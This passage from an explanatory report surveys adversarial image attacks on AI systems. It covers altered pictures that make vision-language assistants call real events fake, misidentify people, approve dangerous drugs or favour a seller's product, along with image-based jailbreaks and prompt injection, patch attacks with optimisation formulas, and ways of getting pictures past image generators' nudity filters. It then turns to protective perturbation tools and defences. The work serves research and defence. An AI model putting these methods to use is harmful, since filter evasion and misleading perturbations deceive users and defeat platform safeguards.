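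As with forged matches, a human reviewer can see that the picture is harmless. Review helps less if the platform doesn't say which picture caused the problem, or if the reviewer looks only at the software's result. The account may also stay closed while the user waits for a review, which can be costly for a small business.

In June 2026, Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews some of the company's moderation decisions, said that the way Meta disabled accounts raised "serious questions" about due process (MediaPost, *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*, 2026). In October, *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reported that Meta was still blocking people and organisations without giving clear reasons. Critics accused the company of censorship because the blocks often affected queer and progressive accounts.

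### Has anybody done this deliberately?

None of the studies and news reports discussed here documents a deliberate attack of this kind outside a laboratory. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) says that adversarial examples of every kind have so far had little effect on real-world security, but argues that this may be changing. Its experiments make forbidden pictures look acceptable and mislead assistants in other ways, but none makes a harmless picture look forbidden.

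A real case would be easy to mistake for one of the platform's ordinary errors, as would a case of computed evasion. A user who never learns which picture caused a ban can't have the file examined, and the platform could examine it only if it kept the file and suspected tampering.

Attackers also have easier ways to get somebody banned. They can file false complaints or break into an account and post forbidden material from it. One printing business owner told Boston 25 News that Meta suspended her accounts in 2024 after what she suspects was an attempted hack. She was still locked out in 2026 and estimated that she had lost several thousand dollars in sales.

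## Can an altered picture steer what AI assistants say and do?

An altered picture can make an AI assistant call a real event fake, name the wrong person in a photograph or recommend the worse of two products. Most of the evidence comes from *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, which Jie Zhang and three colleagues at ETH Zurich published in May 2026. They made the alterations using public models and tested them on vision-language models from six companies. Other researchers have since fooled newer models with the same basic technique, but they only asked those models to describe pictures.

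### An honest answer about the wrong picture

Suppose someone alters a photo of a poisonous mushroom so that a model recognises an edible one, then posts it. A user asks an AI assistant whether the mushroom is safe to eat. The assistant says yes, which would be correct if the mushroom were the one it recognises, but a user who trusts the answer could be poisoned. The researchers call this "authority laundering", because the attacker's claim reaches the user as the assistant's own judgement.

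Other attacks use a picture to change how the assistant behaves. In a jailbreak, the picture makes a model ignore its safety rules. *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards* (Zimmerman, 2026) describes how a team at Florida International University jailbroke small models with altered pictures, such as one of a panda. In a prompt injection, the picture contains instructions, like the ones Trail of Bits hid in its test pictures.

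Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests and to distrust instructions inside pictures. That training doesn't help against authority laundering, because the user asks an ordinary question and the model answers it as it normally would. The researchers also cite earlier findings that jailbreak pictures often fail on models they weren't made for, while pictures that cause a model to misrecognise something work more consistently across models.

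To work out what such an attack could achieve, the researchers imagine an attacker who fully controls what the model recognises. The user asks about one picture, but the model recognises a different one and gives the honest answer for that one, which the user takes to be about the picture they see. The attacker can therefore obtain any statement that would be an honest answer about some picture, but no others.

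An honest model with access to the news won't name a living person when asked "who died today?", whatever picture it is shown. An attacker can get around this with a vaguer question. In the study's example, the user sees a headline about the death of an unnamed billionaire, while the model recognises a portrait of Elon Musk. Asked "who is it?", the model correctly names Musk, and anyone who reads the answer next to the headline will think he has died.

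Real attackers can only approximate this control. The researchers used the transfer attack on embeddings described earlier, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 in most tests. The target can be a phrase instead of a picture, since CLIP represents text and images in the same way. The researchers deliberately used only methods that are about ten years old, to show how much an attacker could do with them.

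### Calling real events fake

The researchers took eight photographs of well-documented events, including the Apollo 11 moon landing, the September 11 attacks and the arrival of Hungarian Jews at Auschwitz. They altered each one to match the phrase "fake news" and asked six models whether the event was real. Each model answered five times per photograph, or 40 times in all, and another language model sorted the answers. The share of answers that called the event fake ranged from 37.5% to 100%, depending on the model.

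Every model except Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen 3.6 Plus was fooled in most cases. The paper names only Claude as an exception, but Qwen was fooled in 47.5% of cases. Even Claude's 15 false answers were spread over at least seven of the eight photographs, so an attacker on a social network could repeat the question until the assistant gave the desired answer, then share only that answer.

It is less clear why the models answered this way. The table of results has no comparison with the unaltered photographs or with random noise of the same strength. The files had been manipulated, and ChatGPT described the moon landing image as appearing "altered / synthetic". In a separate test, models could identify the manipulated picture in a pair by its visible noise. Some of the "fake" verdicts may therefore refer to the file rather than the event. Either way, a user who wanted to know whether the event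 happened would be misled.

The tests with medicines don't have this problem. The researchers altered a photo of Roaccutane, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, to resemble a supplement for pregnant women. Five of the six models called it safe during pregnancy in all five attempts. The sixth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, recognised the drug and gave a warning. However, this test used a single picture and needed a budget of 32/255, at which the changes are usually visible. In two further demonstrations, Grok, the assistant built into the social network X, approved a death cap mushroom as food and supplied a recipe for pufferfish.

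### Naming the wrong person

For a larger test, the researchers took portraits of ten public figures and made nine altered copies of each, one to resemble each of the other nine people. They showed the 90 pictures to four models and asked who was in them. They left out GPT-5.4 and Claude, which refuse to identify people in photos.

| Model | Called the event fake | Named the attacker's chosen person | Failed to name the true person |
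|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini | 100% (3 Pro Image Preview) | 22% (3.1 Pro) | 84% (3.1 Pro) |
| xAI's Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 54% | 96% |
| Meta's Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 36% | 96% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.4 | 67.5% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 49% | 88% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | Not tested | Not tested |

Stopping a model from recognising somebody was much easier than making it name a chosen person instead. In the last column, a model counts as fooled whenever it didn't name the true person, even if it named a third person or nobody. The table of results doesn't include how often the models recognised the unaltered portraits.

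The chosen identity was easier to impose when both people were the same gender, but this comparison rests on only six men and four women, and differences in pose or camera angle may also have contributed. The models named the chosen person much more often with a perturbation of 16/255 than with one of 8/255. At 4/255 they almost never did, so an attacker who wants a particular name can't make the change much fainter than 8/255.

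The attack also worked on screenshots of news articles, though less predictably. The researchers altered a screenshot of a report about an arrest for drug dealing so that it resembled a picture of Musk. Grok and Qwen named him as the subject in all five attempts, GPT-5.4 and Claude declined to answer, and the other two named neither him nor the real subject. A second article, about the death of the South Korean actor Ahn Sung-ki, named him in the headline. GPT-5.4, Claude and every other model except Llama named Musk as its subject in every attempt, so a rule against identifying people is not a dependable safeguard. The researchers suspect GPT-5.4 and Claude declined the first time because the article was about a crime.

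A user who doubts an assistant's answer might try a reverse image search, which looks for copies of a picture on the web. But when the researchers submitted an altered photo of Donald Trump, Google returned results about Musk. For an altered photo of the serial killer Ted Bundy, Google, Bing and the Russian search engine Yandex returned only generic results. The researchers conclude that letting an assistant search the web is unlikely to help, since the perturbation misleads the search too. Two pictures are too few to show how often this happens, but they suggest that the search engines rely at least partly on embeddings, because such small changes would normally leave a perceptual hash almost unchanged.

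### Recommending the wrong product

A dishonest seller has a reason to alter pictures if customers let an assistant choose for them. The researchers showed the six models photos of two watches, a basic $50 one and a $440 Casio G-Shock, and every model recommended the Casio. After the researchers altered the photo of the $50 watch to resemble a $10,000 Rolex, every model recommended the $50 watch.

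A seller could also sabotage a competitor. All six models preferred an Apple Watch to a cheaper Samsung until the researchers altered the Apple Watch photo to resemble a toy watch made of candy. The main text says most models then changed their recommendation, while a caption says all did. The budget was only 4/255, which almost never made the models name the chosen person in the portraits. It was probably enough here because the Apple Watch only had to look less valuable to lose the comparison.

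In a demonstration closer to real shopping, the researchers took a screenshot of Amazon's results for "smart watch", replaced one product's photo with an altered picture of a candy watch and gave the screenshot to ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser with a built-in assistant. Atlas recommended the candy watch as "more premium" than the others. The assistant only gave an opinion on the screenshot and didn't buy anything.

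Each of these demonstrations used one set of products, so none provides a success rate. The related attacks in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* succeeded less than half the time on the older GPT-4o. Assistants that compare products in a real shop can also use the brand, price and customer reviews, which a seller can't change by altering a photo.

### Getting past the filters of image generators

The researchers also tested whether perturbations could get pictures past nudity filters and restrictions on what image generators may edit. The image generators refused every original picture but accepted 70% to 100% of the altered ones, depending on the service and the restriction. Two commercial nudity detectors passed all the altered pictures they received, although they had flagged the originals with high confidence.

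Even when an altered picture passed the check as harmless, the generated picture usually showed what people could see in the original, which is why these attacks are useful. The researchers think that the check and the generator rely on different information. The check probably depends on the embedding, which the perturbation has moved towards something acceptable, while the generator works from the visible content, which has hardly changed.

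This explanation fits the results, but the companies don't disclose how their systems work, so the researchers could only infer it from the output. In some cases, the generated face only resembled the person in the original, which suggests that the perturbation also affects the generator a little. *MIRAGE*, discussed in the previous section, did the opposite and made similar services refuse harmless edits. Together, the two studies indicate that an attacker can get such filters to allow or refuse edits without having access to them.

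### What gives the attack away

Text in a picture often defeats the attack, because current models are good at reading it. When the researchers altered only the photo in a news article, the attack failed on every model. It worked when they altered the whole screenshot, but failed again when the question drew attention to the text. When asked what the article said about the person, the model read the headline, looked up the full article and gave the right name. For the same reason, the attack on the medicine boxes needed four times the usual budget.

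A long answer can also expose the attack. Grok recommended a pair of unbranded, worn-out shoes over new ones, then praised their "Air Jordan styling". In another test, the researchers altered a picture of a box of Tylenol, a common painkiller, to resemble Roaccutane. Grok warned that the drug could harm an unborn child, then discussed Roaccutane by name. When the researchers asked for a single sentence, Grok gave the same wrong warning but did not name Roaccutane. The researchers also asked for short answers in several other demonstrations, so a user who asked an open question might be harder to fool.

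The changes are partly visible, and at high resolution people can sometimes make out features of the target. When the researchers started from random noise and altered it to match the phrase "Elon Musk is smoking", the result contained a smoking figure that looked like Musk and legible fragments of the words. They suggest that the perturbations transfer so well because they contain real features of the target, which any model with an encoder similar enough to CLIP may recognise.

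The researchers also chose the source and target pictures by hand. They say they picked the case studies to show a range of outcomes and didn't cherry-pick successes, and the test with 90 portraits supports this because it used every possible pair. They call their success rates strict lower bounds because a real attacker could test several versions in private and publish the best one. That is reasonable for an attacker who can choose both pictures, but someone who has to alter one particular photo, especially one with writing on it, might do worse than the study suggests.

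### A patch that works on any picture

The ETH Zurich researchers changed every pixel slightly and made a separate perturbation for each picture. In *CaptionFool*, a study from March, Parekh (2026) changed only a few small areas, but by as much as necessary, and looked for one pattern that would work on any picture.

His target was BLIP, a public model from 2022 that writes captions. Models of this kind divide a picture into small squares, called patches, and work out how the patches relate to each other. Parekh first identified the patches to which BLIP gave the most weight across a batch of photos. He then looked for pixel changes δ in those patches that minimise

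the sum over all training pictures *x* of L(f(x + M · δ), c),

where *f* is the captioning model, *c* is the caption the attacker wants and *L* measures how far the model is from producing it. *M* is 1 inside the chosen patches and 0 everywhere else, so the rest of the picture stays as it was.

Parekh prepared the pattern using 20 photos and tested it on 50 from a different collection. With 7 of 577 patches changed, or about 1.2% of the picture, BLIP produced the chosen word in 94–96% of cases on average. The words ranged from "balloon" to insults and racist slang. With three patches changed, the average fell to 46–61%, depending on the type of word.

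These rates are high because the attacker had full access to the model. Parekh tested no other model and leaves open whether the pattern would work on newer ones. Viewers may notice a few noisy squares because the changes inside each patch can be strong, although Parekh says changing so few patches keeps the attack imperceptible.

He also warns that an attacker could make a model write slang that word filters don't recognise. The study shows that an attacker can make BLIP produce such words, but it doesn't report testing them against a filter. The attack is most relevant to services that run a public captioning model unchanged, for example to describe pictures to blind users. An attacker could download the same model and prepare one pattern to use on every picture they post.

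### Tests on newer models

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* was included in the 2026 programme of the International Conference on Machine Learning. Later studies have tested the underlying technique on newer models by altering one picture to resemble another and asking the model for a short description. The attack counts as a success if a second language model rates this description as similar enough to the first model's description of the other picture. These studies haven't repeated the experiments with news photos, medicines or products.

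*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* tested five commercial models on 1,000 pairs of pictures in August 2026. In November, *Beyond Random Starts* (Shahgir, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested three even newer models. Both studies used a perturbation budget of 16/255, twice the budget usually used at ETH Zurich.

| Company | August 2026 | November 2026 |
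|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 56–61% (three versions of GPT-5.6) | 37% (GPT-6.1 Sol) |
| Anthropic | 76% (Claude Opus 5) | 72% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Google | 81% (Gemini 3.7 Flash) | 51% (Gemini 4 Argon) |

Lenient scoring can't explain the high rates in August, because two older attack methods in the same study succeeded less than 1% of the time under the same scoring rule. Those methods were tested on a slightly earlier set of commercial models.

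The two studies used different attacks, pictures and judges, so the lower rates in November don't prove that the newest models are more robust. The choice of pictures alone makes a large difference. With a second collection of photos, the rates in the November study fell to 17% for GPT-6.1 Sol, 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 36% for Gemini 4 Argon.

No company's model resists altered pictures best in every test. Claude was fooled least often by the historical photographs but most often in November. Resistance seems to depend on the question as well as on the model's encoder, so a good result in one kind of test is weak evidence of how a model will do in another.

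Success also depends heavily on how visible the change is allowed to be. On six public models, a version of the attack by Shahgir and colleagues succeeded in 69% of cases when the change was limited to 16/255, and in about 25% when it was limited to 8/255. The second figure is close to the lower end of the ETH Zurich results for portraits, which also used a limit of 8/255.

The main contribution of the November study is a way to run the attack with less computing. Ordinary attacks start from random noise and improve it over hundreds of steps. Shahgir and colleagues trained a small network on about 50,000 pairs of pictures to produce a better starting point, which the usual method then refines. From there, 50 steps achieved slightly more than 300 steps from random noise. Even without refinement, the network's output succeeded in 55% of cases on the public models, using about a hundredth of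 the computing of an established attack that did worse. The researchers present this as a way to protect large collections of pictures from automated scraping, but a seller with thousands of product photos could also use it.

These attacks also work on the products people use every day. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows examples from October in which the normal browser versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude misdescribed altered pictures. All three described a picture of a pizza in terms of elephants and their habitat. In another example, an altered picture of a bird only shifted the descriptions towards metallic or scissor-like features. These examples are illustrations, so they don't show how often the attack works on these products.

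### How the companies have responded

The ETH Zurich researchers reported their findings to xAI on 3 February 2026 and offered to wait two months before publishing. They had received no reply by the time the paper appeared. The paper mentions no reports to the other five companies.

Companies may not regard such attacks as security flaws in their products. Paz reports in *Poisoned Typeface* that the security firm LayerX used a custom font to show web users different text from what their AI assistants read, and that every company it contacted except Microsoft called the problem out of scope.

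## Do altered photos protect people from face search and AI training?

Some people alter their pictures to stop companies from using them. They use the same kind of perturbation as the attackers in earlier sections, but the model they target belongs to someone who copied their photos or artwork without asking. The best-known tools had some success when they appeared, but researchers have since defeated all of them. Nobody can strengthen the protection on a picture that a company has already copied.

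### Hiding a face from a search

A face search company collects photos of people whose names it knows, often from social media, and stores an embedding of each face. When a customer submits a photo of a stranger, the software computes an embedding of the face and returns the stored photos with the closest embeddings.

Suppose a street photo of Alice is at a distance of 0.4 from her posted photos and 0.9 from the nearest photo of anyone else. The search finds Alice. If she alters her photos before posting them so that their distance from the street photo grows to 1.1, the search returns the other person instead. This works even though Alice can't alter the street photo.

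Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, presented a free program from the University of Chicago that works this way. It picks another person whose face has a very different embedding, takes a photo *z* of that person and looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

distance(E(x + δ), E(z)), as long as the visible change stays below a limit ρ.

Here *x* is the user's photo and E is the encoder of a public face recognition model, which serves as a surrogate. The program measures the visible change by structural similarity, not by the largest change to any pixel value. The method works if somebody in the company's database looks more like the real Alice than her altered photos do, even if the person in *z* is not in the database. It therefore works better when the database contains more people. In one test, it succeeded in 68% of cases with two people in the database and in over 99%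 with more than six.

The researchers also tested services from Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese company Face++. They gave each service 50 altered photos of a team member, then asked it to recognise 32 unaltered ones. None of the services recognised any of the 32 when the alterations were made using a surrogate model trained to withstand small perturbations. With an ordinary surrogate, Amazon still recognised about two thirds of them and Face++ recognised all 32.

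A larger test produced much worse results for Fawkes. Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021), in *LowKey*, built a competing tool that simply pushes a photo's embedding away from where it was. It uses four surrogates and maximises

the average over i of [d(Eᵢ(x), Eᵢ(x + δ)) + d(Eᵢ(x), Eᵢ(G(x + δ)))] − α · LPIPS(x, x + δ),

where *d* is the squared distance and *G* blurs the picture, so that the perturbation still works after smoothing. LPIPS is the measure of visible change mentioned earlier, and α sets how much it counts.

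The team altered the posted photos of 100 celebrities and mixed them with photos of 430 others. The Amazon test also included a million more pictures. The table shows how often the services recognised new, unaltered photos of the 100 celebrities.

| Posted photos | Amazon, closest match | Amazon, among the 50 closest | Microsoft, closest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93.7% | 95.4% | 90.5% |
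| Altered with Fawkes | 77.5% | 94.9% | 74.2% |
| Altered with LowKey | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.1% |

The middle column matters because police often want a list of possible suspects. Fawkes made almost no difference to the results in that column. Cherepanova and colleagues had a rival tool to promote, but their test is better evidence than one that used photos of a single researcher.

Fawkes also changed some photos more than its developers suggested. *Oriole* (2021) reports a test with 54 high-resolution portraits in which the changes were plainly visible.

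### A posted photo stays the same

People who try to evade a moderation filter can adapt to it, because they choose the picture after the platform has chosen its model. With face search, the user posts the photo first, and a company that copies it can later use any model on it, including one that didn't exist when the photo was posted. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues argue in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021) that this makes lasting protection impossible.

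Researchers tested LowKey and two versions of Fawkes on more than 50,000 photos of 530 celebrities. In each of 20 trials, they simulated one celebrity posting only altered photos, then checked whether a face recognition system could recognise that person in unaltered ones. A standard model got 55–77% of the unaltered photos wrong, depending on the tool, compared with 8% for people who had not protected their photos.

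The researchers then tested how a company that knows about the tools could respond. The tools are publicly available, so the researchers used them to alter photos of half the celebrities and trained the model to give each person's altered and unaltered photos similar embeddings. After that, the model recognised users of the tools as well as it recognised everyone else. The researchers also trained a detector that caught 99.8% of the altered photos, and 99.8% of the photos it flagged were altered.

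A company that knows nothing about the tools can wait for newer face recognition models that the tools don't work against. The first version of Fawkes, from July 2020, substantially raised the error rate of only one of the seven models tested, the one its developers had used as a surrogate. The second version, from April 2021, worked against several standard models but failed against MagFace, a newer one. LowKey still worked against MagFace but failed against a version of CLIP that the researchers had trained on faces.

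These tests provide less evidence about the effect of time than the argument needs. MagFace appeared a month before the second version of Fawkes, and CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues knew of no face search system built on CLIP. The results show that a sufficiently different model defeats the protection, which is the familiar problem of transfer. The researchers ran one test over a longer period, using everyday pictures instead of faces. Perturbations made on four leading models from 2015 worked well on other models of that time but hardly at all on much later ones. Such a decline isn't inevitable, since perturbations prepared on versions of CLIP still misled commercial assistants in 2026. But a user can't know in advance which surrogate models will produce perturbations that keep working, and a company can still retrain its model to defeat them.

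Updating the tool doesn't fix photos altered with an earlier version. One of the models misidentified a user every time when all their photos had been altered with the second version of Fawkes, but only 6% of the time when half the photos still had the first version's perturbation.

A single unaltered photo can have the same effect. Someone hiding their face needs every photo to stay hidden, whereas the pornographic advertisers on Tieba needed only one version of a picture to get past the filter. If each of 50 posted photos has a 98% chance of staying hidden, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that all 50 stay hidden is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. Shan and colleagues acknowledged that friends and employers also post photos. They reported over 80% protection even when half the photos were unaltered, but only by using an additional false identity. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point out that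 a company could also use only photos posted before the tools appeared, because faces change slowly.

Their own test was artificial. The photos came from a tidy research collection, and only one person at a time used a tool, which may have helped the company. But the tools may have benefited too, because the photos were already cropped to the face, so the perturbations didn't have to survive unknown processing.

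### Disguising a style, spoiling a model

According to Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist*, an artist found Fawkes while looking for a way to protect photos of herself, and wrote to the Chicago lab to ask whether it could do the same for her art. The lab later developed two tools for artists.

Glaze is meant to stop people from imitating a particular artist. An imitator trains a public image generator further on a few of the artist's pictures, then asks it for new ones in the same style. Glaze changes a picture's embedding so that the generator learns a different style, while people still see the original one. The lab released the program in March 2023. *Glaze* (2023) describes early tests in which the protection survived smoothing and an imitation method that needs only one picture. The developers also warned that imitators could use works from before Glaze existed, and that any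 such system would struggle to be "future-proof".

Nightshade alters pictures so that they can damage an image generator trained on them. The altered pictures look normal and match their captions, but their embeddings resemble those of something else. If a company trains a generator on enough pictures of castles with embeddings like those of lorries, people who ask for a castle may get something like a lorry. The purpose is to make training on other people's work risky enough that companies respect requests not to use it. *Nightshade* (2023) reports that a small number of altered pictures can be enough, so the tool could have an effect even if a company collected only a fraction of the ones artists post.

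Together, people have downloaded the two programs almost nine million times, according to the University of Cambridge.

### Taking the protection off again

IMPRESS was an early attempt to remove Glaze's protection. Glaze's developers objected in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (2023) that its evaluation relied on automatic scores instead of human judgements, and that IMPRESS did badly on the work of contemporary artists.

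In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024), Hönig, Rando and colleagues tried to answer both objections. They tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, on the work of five historical and five contemporary artists. Before training the generator, they treated the protected pictures with ordinary software for cleaning or enlarging images. Paid online workers then compared the resulting imitations with ones made from the same artist's unprotected work. If the protection no longer had any effect, the workers would prefer each kind about equally often.

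The researchers conclude that an imitator can easily bypass all three tools, and that the best imitations were as good as those made from unprotected art. In preliminary tests, they weakened Glaze's protection considerably just by training the generator with a different standard program.

Few of the artists the researchers approached wanted to take part in a study that exposed these weaknesses, so most of the judges had no special knowledge of art. An artist might notice flaws that these judges missed, but the researchers reply that most people who buy art are not artists either.

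The Glaze team confirmed that the method largely removed the first version's protection and had some effect on the second, and they released version 2.1 in response. They also argued that the method replaces many of the picture's own pixels with guesses, which destroys details of the style the imitator wants to copy. The loss of detail is greatest for faces and textured work and smallest for flat, smooth styles such as cartoons. The team later added that the researchers' own code produced better pictures than the copy the team had first tested, which weakens this argument. *GLEAN* (2024) then reported promising results in removing version 2.1's protection as well.

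In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) used the approach that had worked against the face tools. They produced protected pictures with the public programs, then trained a model to recognise the perturbations and subtract them. The model detected 99.98% of the pictures altered with Nightshade and flagged none of the unaltered ones. The team also reports success against Glaze and other tools, and says a single model can recognise several kinds of protection.

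Detection alone wouldn't defeat Nightshade because, as its developers point out, a company that finds the altered pictures and leaves them out of its training data has done what the artist asked. LightShed is a greater threat because it also cleans the pictures, so a company could train on them anyway. Its developers say they want to prompt better tools, and they share the code only on request and for research.

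Removing the protection may soon require no special software. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that ordinary AI image-editing models can defeat many kinds of protection, and predicts that the problem will grow as those models improve.

### Refusing only the harmful questions

People can now ask an AI assistant where a photo was taken or what illness the person in it has. Older protective perturbations are meant to make the assistant refuse every question, which also blocks harmless uses such as describing the photo to a blind person. In *Answer It or Not?*, an October 2026 preprint, Bai, Ren and colleagues tried to block only questions about private matters.

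The ProAda method prepares the perturbation with two sets of questions. For private questions, it moves the model's answer towards "Unknown". For ordinary questions, such as whether there is a building in the picture, it keeps the answer close to the model's answer for the original photo. It also varies the private questions during preparation, so that the perturbation doesn't depend on their exact wording.

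The researchers tested 200 photos with a budget of 16/255, using 240 private questions and 190 ordinary ones. They had not used most of these questions in the preparation.

| Model | Private questions: answer changed | Ordinary questions: answer kept |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 (used to prepare the perturbation) | 93% | 92% |
| InstructBLIP | 54% | 98% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 37% | 87% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 10% | 97% |

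On BLIP-2, this was a clear advance, since the best older method kept only 82% of the ordinary answers. But LLaVA still gave its original answer to about 90% of the private questions, so someone seeking private information could switch models. Even the 54% for InstructBLIP makes the method look better than it is, because any changed answer counts as a success, including a different guess. InstructBLIP answered "Unknown" less than 10% of the time.

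Processing the photos also weakened the effect. Rotation cut the share of "Unknown" answers on BLIP-2 from 93% to 62%, while blur, noise and similar changes cut it to about 80%. All four models are small public models from around 2023, and the study, unlike *MIRAGE*, doesn't test any commercial systems.

### Is weak protection better than none?

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues think these tools can leave people worse off. Someone who trusts the tool may post photos they would otherwise have kept offline, and a company can then find that person more easily. News coverage can encourage that trust. BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* is undated but shows Fawkes running on Windows 11, which came out several months after the critique.

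The developers accept that others will break their tools but still consider them useful. In their reply to Hönig and colleagues, the Glaze team compare their work to virus scanners and spam filters, which are useful even though attackers keep finding ways around them. They say most artists understand this and will treat their pictures again when a new version appears. According to a summary by the University of Chicago's computer science department, Emily Wenger, who helped develop Fawkes, told *MIT Technology Review* that companies would exploit loopholes in any regulation and that tools like Fawkes help where regulation falls short. Her colleague Ben Zhao also expected countermeasures but told the department that such tools would still have a significant role.

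The comparison with virus scanners fails for the reason Radiya-Dixit and colleagues identified. An updated scanner protects the same computer, but an updated Glaze does nothing for a picture that an imitator saved last year. The tools can still hinder an imitator who doesn't bother to clean the pictures, or a company that hasn't noticed the problem. But once a large company has trained one model to resist or remove a tool's perturbations, it can use that model on every picture from that tool, while users have to process each picture themselves.

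The harm from false reassurance depends on what people would do without the tool. Artists usually have to show their work online to find customers, so for them the only downsides of imperfect protection may be some processing time and a slight loss of image quality. The law may offer them little protection, because copyright covers particular works and not a style, as legal analysts noted when ChatGPT users began copying the look of Studio Ghibli's films in 2025. Someone hiding from a stalker can choose not to post at all, and a tool that fails after one unprotected photo is a poor reason for them to start posting.

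## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

A platform can make its classifier harder to fool, or it can arrange the steps around the classifier so that a mistake does less harm. Making the classifier more robust reduces its accuracy and mainly protects against small changes to pixel values. Adding different kinds of checks and suspending accounts also help against images that are blurred or partly covered. But these measures are much less effective if attackers can replace their accounts or practise on a copy of the model.

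### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to lower its average error on labelled pictures. Adversarial training lowers the error on the worst version of each picture that an attacker could make within the budget. If θ stands for the weights and L for the error, the developer looks for the θ that minimises

the average over (x, y) of max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i.

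The maximum covers all permitted perturbations δ, and nobody can compute it exactly for a large network. Developers approximate it by attacking their own model with a few steps of projected gradient descent. They then adjust the weights so that the model classifies the altered pictures correctly, and repeat both stages for every batch of training pictures. Each attack step takes about as much computing as a training step, so training with a three-step attack takes about four times as much computing as ordinary training. *Auto-ART* (2026) credits the formulation to Aleksander Madry and colleagues.

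The linear classifier from the first section shows why adversarial training also reduces accuracy. Suppose that one pixel value is on average 10/255 higher in forbidden pictures than in harmless ones. This is a weak clue, but a classifier can combine thousands of such clues. Each kind of picture lies on average 5/255 from the midpoint, so an attacker who can change each value by up to 8/255 can push it past the midpoint and turn the clue into evidence for the wrong answer. Adversarial training therefore teaches the model to ignore such clues. This makes the model harder to fool but leaves it with less information for classifying unaltered pictures.

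The public leaderboard RobustBench tests defended models with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four strong attacks. It doesn't list ordinary models, so *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares RobustBench's results with those of ordinary models. The table shows the most robust model in each of three tests. ImageNet contains everyday photographs in 1,000 categories, and the two CIFAR collections contain tiny pictures in 10 and 100 categories.

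| Test and budget | Defended model, unaltered pictures | Defended model, under attack | Best ordinary model, unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |

The ImageNet model is 12 percentage points less accurate on unaltered pictures than the best ordinary model, and it gets more than a third of the attacked ones wrong. Its budget of 4/255 is half or a quarter of what most of the attacks on commercial assistants used. The 12-point gap overstates the accuracy lost to robustness, because the best ordinary model also has a better design. ImageNet's defended models are on average 8.5 points less accurate than ordinary models of the same architecture. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so developers may have done better since.

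Whether the loss is worthwhile depends on how many pictures attackers alter. Under Raff and colleagues' break-even rule, described earlier, a platform could give up nearly 9 points of accuracy if attackers altered 0.1% of pictures and each evasion did 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error. But the rule assumes that the robust model does as well on attacked pictures as on others. If it gets only 62% of attacked pictures right, the limit falls to about 6 points, less than the average ImageNet model loses. The limit is probably lower still against outsiders, who can't compute the gradient and so would fool even the ordinary model less often.

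Adversarial training also prepares a model only for the kind of change it was trained on. *Auto-ART* cites a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. Accuracy fell below random guessing when each model was scored on its worst result. Stimberg and colleagues found that adversarial training made models worse at recognising visibly disguised pictures, the kind evaders are known to post.

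A study from November suggests that defended models still don't sort pictures quite as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that pairs of defended classifiers labelled differently, for example as a lion and a golden retriever. They then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The four classifiers used to make the pictures agreed with people about half the time on average, but the design guaranteed this, because one classifier in each pair had to disagree with whatever a person chose. In a fairer test, 17 other defended models agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. An attacker who can post any picture could look for ones that people and the models label differently.

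### Cleaning the picture, or voting on noisy copies

A platform can leave its classifier unchanged and clean each picture first, for example by blurring it, recompressing it or rebuilding it with another model. Kurakin and colleagues found that this works well against attackers who haven't prepared for it. But blur and compression hardly affected the *MIRAGE* portraits, which Nasery and colleagues had prepared to withstand such processing.

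Attackers who know that the platform processes pictures can optimise for it. They look for the perturbation that maximises

the average over T of L(f(T(x + δ)), y),

where T stands for all the blurs, crops and compressions the platform might apply. If a cleaning step has no usable gradient, they can replace it with a smooth approximation when they compute the direction of the attack. Many published defences looked strong only because they made the gradient misleading or hard to compute, so standard attacks got stuck. The forbidden picture could still be altered successfully, but those attacks didn't find the way to do it.

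The same model can have different measured accuracy under two standard attacks. Reznik and colleagues report that a defended ResNet-101, a common classifier, kept 46.5% accuracy under 100 steps of projected gradient descent and 42.2% under AutoAttack. RobustBench restricts which kinds of defence can enter its leaderboard because some only make particular attacks fail. It accepts models with a mathematical proof of robustness, and it invites researchers to contribute better attacks.

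Randomised smoothing offers such a proof. The software makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each and takes a majority vote of the classifier's answers. A slightly altered picture produces almost the same range of noisy copies as the original, so the vote can't change abruptly. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues showed in 2019 that if a share *p* of all possible noisy copies gets the winning label, no perturbation with a total length below

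R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

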